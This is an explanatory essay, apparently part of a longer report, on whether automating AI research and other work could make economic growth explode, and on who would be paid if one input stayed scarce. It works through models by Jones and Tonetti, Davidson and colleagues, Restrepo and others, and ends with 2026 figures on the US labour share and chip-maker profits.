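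All of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in speed leads to another, which a shortage of compute would prevent.

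If compute became the limiting factor, the pace of progress would level off even as AI kept taking over research tasks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would cause this within the next year. Davidson expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI can do all of the research, even if a shortage of compute then prevents any further acceleration.

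## What happens to growth if automation keeps reaching the remaining tasks?

Faster AI research affects the rest of the economy mainly through the tasks that the resulting systems can take over. The earlier gains from unlimited software or office work were calculated for a fixed list of automated tasks, so output rose once to a new level and growth then fell back. If machines keep taking over more tasks, the gains continue. Growth then depends on how fast machines take over new tasks and whether they eventually take over all of them.

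Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks. Machines do 50 of them at almost no cost, and 100 workers share the other 50, two to a task. If machines take over five more, the same workers share 45 tasks. Each scarce task now gets more labour, and there are fewer scarce tasks to hold everything back. At an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, output rises by 23%. When machine work is plentiful, output per person is proportional to

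(1 / fraction of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ)).

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) used this relationship to show that steady automation can produce steady growth. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, output per person eventually grows at a rate of x/(1 − σ). With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of 2%, the American average since 1870. The tasks never run out, because each year's 1% is taken from a smaller remainder. After a century, people would still do 37% of the tasks they do today.

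In their example, machines' share of income rises from zero and levels off at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly all the tasks. Work that machines do cheaply earns little, so most spending goes to the few tasks that still need people. This is Baumol's cost disease again, but growth stays steady because the set of tasks with slow productivity growth keeps shrinking. If automation stopped while people still did some tasks, growth would fall to the rate at which people improved at those tasks.

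The same reasoning applies to research. Aghion and colleagues find that a single burst of automation in research raises the level of technology but usually doesn't change its long-run growth rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If automation continues, the growth rate rises, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

Full automation is different because machines can then produce more machines without people. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 35 cents of output a year, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 2% a year (0.2 × 35% − 5%). If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 9% a year, and another doubling raises this to 23%. Growth keeps rising for as long as technology improves, which is what economists mean by explosive growth.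 If machines also do all the research, technology itself improves faster and faster, and in the equations output becomes infinite on a particular date. Output can't be infinite in a real economy, so the date is better read as the point by which something missing from the equations, such as land or energy, must have begun to limit growth.

Aghion and colleagues find that when σ is below one, growth explodes only if machines take over every task. When σ equals one, growth explodes once machines take over a large enough fraction of tasks. Much of the disagreement between later models comes from this difference.

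### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from machines reaching new tasks. Their answer depends on what counts as automation. A shop replaces a cashier with a machine when the two cost the same, so on the day of the switch it saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves every year and the cashier hardly does. They write total factor productivity (TFP) growth as

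TFP growth = growth common to all tasks + machines' share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people).

For US private business since 1950, the figures are roughly −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had never taken on a task they weren't already doing in 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. With compounding, output per unit of input would have risen by about 12% over the 73 years instead of 140%. Machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%, and further improvements would have added hardly anything to output.

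This supports both sides of the bottleneck debate. Enormous progress on a fixed set of tasks would have achieved very little, as people who worry about bottlenecks argue, but the set of automated tasks kept growing. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over those seven decades, automation reached new tasks fast enough to sustain growth but not to speed it up.

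The calculation assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly even with no prospect of using them for anything new. Jones and Tonetti accept that research would presumably have shifted, so the 87% is an accounting figure, not a description of what would have happened.

The data on automation are a bigger weakness, because no statistical agency counts automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti instead asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. Every task had to exist in 1950 and be something a person could do. By these estimates, firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

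If the true rate was half as high, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and the case for automation as the main source of growth no longer holds. The estimate also depends on the elasticity. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation would have removed at least 57% of TFP growth. At σ = 0.5, it would have removed 134%, so productivity would have fallen. In a February 2026 talk, Jones and Tonetti had put automation's contribution at "around half".

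### One model, two futures

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. Part of each year's output funds research. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply, and the extra output funds more research. They ran the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, AI continues the trend of the whole private business sector, where machines improve faster than people by 3.6% a year. In the second, AI makes machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5% a year.

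If past trends continue, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above the level it would reach with constant growth, and growth reaches 2.5% in 2075. In the computer scenario, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth is somewhat faster in the newer runs in Charles Jones's slides from May 2026.

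| Result | March 2026 paper | May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Past trends: income in 2060, compared with constant growth | 13% higher | 15% higher |
| Computer industry: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer industry: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The two scenarios differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback roughly as

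Φ = (people's own improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of GDP.

The numerator of Φ is the growth per person that automation and better workers produce. The denominator is the growth of the resources that pay for research. If Φ is above one, each round of progress is larger than the last and growth explodes. With σ = 0.3, people improving by 0.5% a year and GDP growing by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of 0.95, and a rate of 4% gives 2.06. At 0.95, growth doesn't explode but climbs towards 19% a year, so slowly that the change is barely visible this century.

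The slow forecast is fragile because the threshold is so close to the historical trend. If σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3, and past trends alone would eventually make growth explode. With the σ of 0.2 that Bayesian Investor reports from a later draft, Φ would be less than 0.9.

Jones and Tonetti find that if past trends continue, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of tasks for good.

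### Software, chips and everything else

In Jones and Tonetti's model, all research adds to a single stock of ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead models a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers, which may then find better software or design better chips.

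Their condition for explosive growth compares two feedback loops with the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In the technological loop, research in one sector speeds up research in another. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. A simplified version for an economy with software, chips and everything else is

r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + f₃ + r₄f₄/(1 − α) > 1.

Each f is the fraction of people's present tasks that AI takes over: f₁ in software research, f₂ in chip research, f₃ in ordinary production and f₄ in all other research. Each r is the return to research, the percentage improvement that follows from 1% more research effort. This return is low where ideas quickly get harder to find. α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. The software and chip terms make up the technological loop, because both kinds of progress directly increase the supply of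 AI workers. The other two terms make up the economic loop, because automating production and other research raises the output that pays for hardware. Dividing by 1 − α accounts for the extra machines that firms buy as they get richer.

Suppose r is 1 for software, 5 for chips and a third for other research, and α is also a third. If AI takes over the same fraction f of tasks everywhere, the left side is f × (1 + 5 + 1 + 0.5), or 7.5f, and growth explodes once f exceeds 13%. Davidson and colleagues report this threshold for automation spread evenly across the economy. It is so low largely because of chips, which account for two thirds of the total. If the value of r for chips were 2 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 22%.

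Automation need not advance evenly. With the same numbers, full automation of software research alone would bring the total exactly to 1. Automating 5% of everything else as well would raise it to about 1.3, well into the explosive range. In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI, this combination makes output infinite within six years, which they call a singularity. The shortage of computing power for experiments could delay or stop the software part of this loop.

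The six-year result also assumes that σ = 1. Each automated task then keeps its share of costs, so 5% automation contributes as much to the feedback after AI has grown a millionfold as it did at the start. If σ is below one, that contribution shrinks as AI becomes more abundant. For example, if AI did 13% of the work by cost, σ were 0.5, and AI became 100 times as abundant without taking on new tasks, its share of costs would fall to about 0.15%. An economy that had just passed the explosion threshold would then fall far below it.

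### A race between more AI and fewer human tasks

Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. For each 1% increase in the supply of AI labour relative to human labour, machines must take over at least (1 − σ)% of the tasks people still do.

This rule follows from how the shares of income change. When machines already do most tasks, the income of machines relative to that of people is approximately

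(1 / fraction of tasks left to people)^(1/σ) × (AI labour / human labour)^(−(1−σ)/σ).

More AI labour lowers machines' share of income because each unit becomes less valuable, while automating more tasks raises it. The two effects cancel when the remaining tasks shrink by (1 − σ)% for each 1% increase in relative AI labour. If automation is slower than that, machines' share falls and the feedback weakens. If it is at least that fast, the feedback keeps its strength, but growth explodes only if the feedback was strong enough to begin with. In the steady growth that Aghion and colleagues describe, the two effects cancel exactly, because machines per worker grow at rate x/(1 − σ) while people's tasks shrink at rate x.

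The table shows what share of the remaining tasks machines must take over to keep up with a given increase in AI labour.

| AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 43% | 38% | 29% | 13% |
| Grows tenfold | 84% | 80% | 68% | 37% |
| Grows 100-fold | 97% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Grows 1,000-fold | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97% | 75% |

The faster AI labour grows, therefore, the faster automation must reach the remaining tasks to keep up. With σ = 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year is fast enough only if machine labour grows no more than about 2.4% a year faster than human labour. If AI labour doubled every year, machines would have to take over 38% of the remaining tasks annually, more than 20 times the historical rate.

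Automation may be that fast in AI research itself. At the pace Tadepalli estimated, AI would take over about 92% of the research work people still do within a year, enough to keep up with a tenfold increase in AI labour even at σ = 0.2. But this estimate is extrapolated from computer tasks, most of which have answers a program can check. There is no comparable trend for nursing or building work, which matter much more to GDP than AI research does.

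If some essential tasks can never be automated, growth can't accelerate forever, but it could still be rapid for decades. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But their formulas also imply that if machines went from doing 81% of tasks to 97%, and became so productive that only human work was scarce, output per person would be about 18 times today's. Reaching that level in 30 years would require growth to average about 10% a year.

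### Are people the slow input?

Bayesian Investor's criticism is about when the last weak links will be automated. The May version of the computer scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he or she expects robots to match human workers around 2030. The blogger reads Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario as placing machines with general human abilities in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference in dates.

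Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that people will probably keep for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. According to the blog post, something might prevent automation in a few areas, such as dementia care or sport, but further growth does not depend on those areas.

That objection exposes an odd feature of the model. Jones and Tonetti treat research as something bought with ordinary output, so it uses the same mix of tasks as everything else. In the model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore slows the invention of new chips as much as a shortage of engineers does. In reality, a chip company can expand without employing any kindergarten teachers. Its staff may need them for their children, but a fully automated company would have no staff. The model is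 more plausible about living standards, because families would still want childcare however many chips the company made.

Assuming a single stock of ideas has a similar effect, because it rules out the research directed at bottlenecks that Coey expects. Davidson and colleagues partly answer this objection by modeling separate sectors, which lets software and chips advance faster than other technologies. But adding sectors also adds numbers to estimate, and the chip example shows that changing just one of them can move the threshold substantially.

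Jones and Tonetti's measurements also rely on past data, which end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much useful work. Bayesian Investor argues that machines crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning on one task began to help with others, and that the effects had not yet appeared in the data. If that is right, a long record of specialised machines is weak evidence about general ones. The computer scenario is meant to cover such a break, but its speed is still based on an industry that depended on people for its research.

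Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that many earlier inventions, from electric power to the internet, also automated parts of research, but none of them changed long-run American growth. People at the time could have predicted a feedback loop from each of them. Jones's own example is the self-driving car, which was still being introduced more than 20 years after autonomous vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. These cases are good evidence that automating the last few tasks takes a long time, but they all involve machines that could not learn a new job by themselves.

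### Does the bottleneck objection rule out explosive growth?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review nine objections to the idea that AI could bring explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year. They conclude that none is decisive, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

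They mainly complain that people who raise the bottleneck objection rarely give a number. Someone who says land or energy will limit growth should also say whether the limit is 5% a year or 50%. They still list energy, land and capital among the reasons to avoid high confidence, because nobody knows how quickly people could expand the supply.

They also calculate the effect of bottlenecks that remain. If machines can do an unlimited amount of work on 90% of tasks, σ is 0.5 and all other inputs move to the remaining 10%, output rises 100-fold. This one-off gain would count as explosive growth by their definition if it happened within about 18 years. Spread over 50 years, it would mean growth of less than 10% a year.

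Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that σ would have to be below 1/3 to block very large gains, and that values this low are probably outside the plausible range. But their range comes from estimates for capital and labour, which may be too high for tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's values of 0.3 and 0.2 are both below 1/3. Even at σ = 0.2, output would rise 18-fold with 10% of tasks left. The result depends much less on whether σ is below 1/3 than on the 10% figure, for which Erdil and Besiroglu admit they have no good evidence, and on whether workers and machines can move to the remaining tasks.

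It is also a strong assumption that AI could supply inputs without limit. If AI added only nine times the input the economy already had, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

In another of their calculations, firms keep building AI workers as they now build machines. If one AI worker costs $15,000 in chips and electricity, an economy that invests 20% of its output passes 30% annual growth. At $150,000 per worker, it would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. The lower figure rests on a rough guess at how much computing the human brain does, and neither figure includes the cost of a robot body. The calculation assumes σ = 1 between workers and capital and lets firms accumulate both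 without limit, so it estimates how fast an economy could grow without the bottlenecks at issue.

### What growth figures can show so far

Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far. Total output is a less reliable guide to that effect because it also rises when people work more hours. Building a data centre also adds to GDP, whether or not the AI inside is useful, although spending on imported equipment does not count.

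A small effect fits Jones and Tonetti's scenario of continuing past trends, in which income per person is still growing only 2.2% a year in 2040. It doesn't fit their computer scenario, in which growth starts at 4.2% in 2020 and is above 5% by now. Machines throughout the economy have evidently not been improving like computers since 2020. But the starting date was a modelling choice, and the same scenario could begin in 2026 or 2030.

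Today's growth figures cannot contradict the other forecasts of fast growth, because in both, an economy just before the acceleration looks much like the present one. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts when AI does all software research, which no company has yet achieved. Bayesian Investor expects the decisive change to come with capable robots.

Growth figures cannot confirm the slow view soon either, because by 2040 the scenario of continuing past trends differs from constant 2% growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year, far less than ordinary booms and recessions. The share of spending that goes to computing would be a more useful early sign. It has fallen since 2000 as chips got cheaper. If it rose for several years after the construction boom had ended, while the price of computing kept falling, automation would probably be spreading to new tasks faster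 than the tasks already automated were losing value.

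## Who is paid when one input stays scarce?

If a growing share of spending goes to computing, the companies that make and own the chips receive that money as income. Output can therefore grow quickly while most people receive little of the gain. The laboratory with the only licence to write approval reports is a small example of this.

Suppose many companies want to launch medical devices. Each device brings in $10 million, costs $7 million to design, and needs a report from the same laboratory, which can write only four a year. Each company can therefore pay up to $3 million for a report, and competition drives the fee close to that. AI then cuts the cost of a design to $1 million. The fee rises to nearly $9 million, because a company that tried to keep some of its $6 million saving would be outbid. The laboratory's income rises from about $12 million a year to about $36 million for the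 same four reports.

This income lasts only while nobody else can write the reports. If new laboratories could open freely, the fee would fall towards the cost of writing a report, and competition would lead device companies to pass most of the saving on to patients. Similarly, weavers' high pay after spinning was mechanised attracted new weavers and did not last.

When an input becomes abundant, its owners can lose income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output with two inputs, the owners of each input earn 50, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. If the first input becomes ten times as plentiful, output rises to 182. In a competitive market, the owners of the first input now earn 17, although they supply ten times as much as before, and the owners of the second earn 165. The second group's gain of 115 exceeds the 82-unit increase in output. At σ = 1, output would rise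 to 316 and each group would earn 158. A low σ therefore reduces the total gain and concentrates it among the owners of the scarce input, unless people can move from supplying the abundant input to supplying the scarce one.

### A third input besides labour and capital

Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques argue in *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (2021) that digital technology has already made ordinary labour and ordinary capital abundant. Software does work that clerks used to do, and it lets a company deliver more with the same lorries. In their account, the gains go to a third input that computers cannot copy, rather than to ordinary labour or capital. An earlier version of the paper called this input "genius", and the 2021 version calls it a bottleneck. It is still mainly the talent of exceptional people, but it can also be something a company owns, such as an unusually effective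 organisation or a social network that everyone already uses.

If labour and capital are the only inputs and firms earn no extra profit, wages and payments to capital must add up to total output. A technology that raises output must therefore raise wages or the return on capital, at least until the amounts of labour and capital change. But ordinary American wages stagnated, and real interest rates fell after the mid-1980s. Benzell and colleagues report that capital's share of the output of US non-financial companies fell from 29.5% in 1984 to 17.1% in 2012. Labour's share also fell, so some of the income must have gone to something other than labour and capital.

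The researchers found that part of the scarce input's income goes to the highest-paid workers. About 3% of American workers belong to what they call the superstar economy. That proportion has hardly changed since 1980, but the group's share of national income had almost doubled by 2016. Chief executives also earned more in industries and companies that used more information technology, even after allowing for company size.

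The evidence for the rest of the third input's income is much weaker because that income is a residual, meaning whatever does not go to ordinary workers, ordinary capital or taxes. Karabarbounis and Neiman think the residual arises mostly because interest rates measure the cost of capital poorly. Benzell and colleagues disagree, but acknowledge that payments to an unmeasured scarce input look the same as a markup, the amount by which a company with little competition can raise its price above cost. The difference matters for policy because a regulator can reduce markups by opening a market to competitors, but cannot increase the supply of exceptional people.

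### Better pay until the last task

Ordinary workers can own the scarce input too, if machines take over only part of their job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) start from Kremer's O-ring model, in which output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. They add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

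Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks. The quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it, reaching 1 at eight hours. With four hours on each, the product's quality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a perfect product sells for $400, this one sells for $100. A machine that costs almost nothing then takes over the first task at the same quality as the worker, 0.5. The worker spends all eight hours on the second task, so the product's quality doubles to 0.5 and it sells for $200. If employers compete for workers, pay can rise from $100 to almost $200.

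Now suppose a machine learns the second task at a quality of 0.9. An employer could make a $180 product without a worker, so would pay a worker at most $20. The worker is as good at the job as before, but pay now depends on how much better the worker is than the machine. Gans gives a milder warning in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a 2026 guest essay for a project on American workers. He argues that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker's contribution may still be growing while the employer's alternative improves.

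Pay also depends on how many people can do the work that remains, as Gans explains in describing research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with the unusual cases and the clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest, so wages may fall while employment rises. Demand for the work matters too. Lawyers who no longer review documents could spend more time on strategy and attract more clients, or the same amount of legal work could need fewer lawyers.

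Charles Jones gives radiologists as an example of workers who gained. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the fact that reading scans is only one of several complementary tasks in the job, and he thinks automating as much as 75% of a job's tasks can raise its pay. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over everything they do. The rise in radiologists' numbers and pay fits the focus mechanism, but growing demand for scans could also explain it, as could hospitals having automated very little so far.

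Gans and Goldfarb's results show that labour income *can* rise while automation is partial. Cowen quoted the results in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) and concluded that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse, which is a stronger claim than they support. They give little reassurance to anyone who expects automation to become complete.

### When compute can do all the essential work

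In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens after that. His model assumes that AI can eventually do any work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic, divides work by whether growth depends on it. He calls work essential, or "bottleneck work", if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. All other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and the price of that work does not rise without limit. As examples, he suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

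In this model, machines eventually take part in all the essential work. If only people did an essential task, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and an extra hour of it would become so valuable that someone would use compute for it. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H).

Before full automation, labour and compute are complements, so more compute makes workers more valuable. After full automation, their contributions add up, and output is A(Q + H), where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all its workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute.

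A worker therefore earns the value of the compute that the work saves. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work takes ten units of compute, and each unit could produce $4 of output elsewhere, the plumber earns $40 an hour. With a thousand times as much compute, the economy produces far more, but the plumber still earns $40. Potters and waiters whose work is supplementary can't earn more than the value of the compute needed to replace them either, because employers would save money by replacing them at any higher wage.

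Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If Q and H are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If compute (Q) grows to 900 while H stays at 100, they receive 10%, and at 9,900 they receive 1%, although their total pay is the same in all three cases. The owners of compute get rich by owning nearly all the inputs to production, whereas the laboratory got rich by controlling the one input in short supply. But the model takes the growth of compute as given and does not subtract what the owners spend on new chips, so their profits would be smaller than their share of income suggests.

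This future is a long way off, by the figures Restrepo cites. The world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, according to a 2023 estimate, and a human brain may perform 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Those computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion would require 80,000 to 8 million times as much compute, which would take 16 to 23 years to reach if compute doubled every year.

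Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce today, so employers outside it would have to pay at least as well. The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the sole scarce inputs. If data centres bid up the price of land and electricity, people in the zone would pay more for both. Total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still be higher, but a tenant who owns no land might be worse off.

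Individual workers can lose in any case. A skill earns a premium while it is the only way to do some essential task, and the premium disappears when a machine takes over the last task that needs the skill. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly, but wages can drop suddenly if compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms.

The plumber's wage need not stay at $40 in Restrepo's model. In a second version, AI also does research, and better technology raises the output of each unit of compute and each worker by the same percentage. If technology doubled that output, the plumber would earn $80. Labour's share of income would still fall towards zero, because the quantity of compute would also be growing.

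A more recent model, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), likewise makes the outcome depend on relative speed, with labour income collapsing only if the remaining human work disappears faster than productivity grows. Near full automation, labour income is roughly proportional to the share of work that still needs people multiplied by a measure of how productive the rest of the economy makes them. If that share halves while the productivity measure triples, labour income rises by 50%.

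### Physical work that machines never take over

Bara (2025) replies in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that some essential work may always need people. Moravec's paradox is that many things people do without effort, such as walking or handling objects, are much harder for computers than mathematics is. Bara assumes that no amount of compute can automate at least one essential physical task. Labour's share then settles at the weight of physical work in production instead of falling to zero.

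In Bara's numerical example, physical and cognitive work each have a weight of one half, and compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labour's share falls from 100% to 50%. If physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, machines can't do all of it until year 92, and then labour's share falls to zero. Workers keep their 50% share only if physical work needs infinite compute or compute stops growing. The dates are illustrative, since the example has only about 500,000 full-time workers. A workforce a thousand times larger would delay both dates by about 35 years.

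Restrepo's model already allows different tasks to need different amounts of compute, though Bara presents this as the change. The reply adds the possibility that some tasks need infinite compute or that compute is limited, but Bara gives little evidence for either. People do these physical tasks with ordinary bodies, so it is hard to see why a machine never could. Laws and tastes are more plausible reasons why a task might never be automated. For instance, a rule that only a licensed person may approve a drug has the same effect in the model as a task that no machine can do. Restrepo doubts that such tastes will last, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

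The steady 50% also depends on σ being 1 between cognitive and physical work. At σ = 0.5, with the same starting shares, 100 times as much cognitive work would raise physical work's share of income to 99%. So if people who expect strong bottlenecks are right, and only human labour can clear them, workers should end up with nearly all income, through the same mechanism by which the cost disease raises barbers' pay.

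### The labour share and the price of chips

American workers' share of income has instead been falling. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The Saudi business newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026) reports that the share was 53.6% the quarter before and has averaged about 55.6% this decade, and that records start in 1947. By a different measure, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

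Total pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If output had grown by 3% while labour's share fell from 53.6% to 52.8%, total pay would still have risen by about 1.5%. The fall also doesn't establish that AI is responsible. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists globalisation and weaker unions among the causes, along with automation, and the labour share was already falling in many rich countries decades before today's AI.

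Several of the theories fit the decline equally well. Machines may be taking over tasks faster than the remaining human work gains value. The scarce input may be something other than ordinary labour, as Benzell and colleagues argue. Companies may also face less competition than they used to. The figures fit less well with the idea that ordinary workers are the main bottleneck, because σ below one would then raise their share unless automation kept reaching new tasks.

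Makers of scarce chips are earning a great deal. Nvidia, whose chips power many AI data centres, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin was 74.8%, so production costs were about a quarter of revenue. Net profit was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

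This would be expected if chips were the scarce complement to abundant software. But a company with few competitors can earn the same margin by keeping its price high, even if factories could easily make more chips. Some of the profit is also a return on years of research, and some may last only as long as the current boom in data centres. Revenue can double in a year because of higher prices, more chips sold or both, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. One company's profits also don't represent all computing, whose share of US business income had been falling since the dot-com boom.

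The scarce input may also be further back in the supply chain. Jones's examples of weak links include the machines that the Dutch company ASML builds for chip factories. If a shortage of these machines limited the supply of chips, a new rival to Nvidia would have to bid against it for the same factory capacity. More of the income would then go to the factories and their suppliers, and AI developers might still pay nearly as much for each chip.
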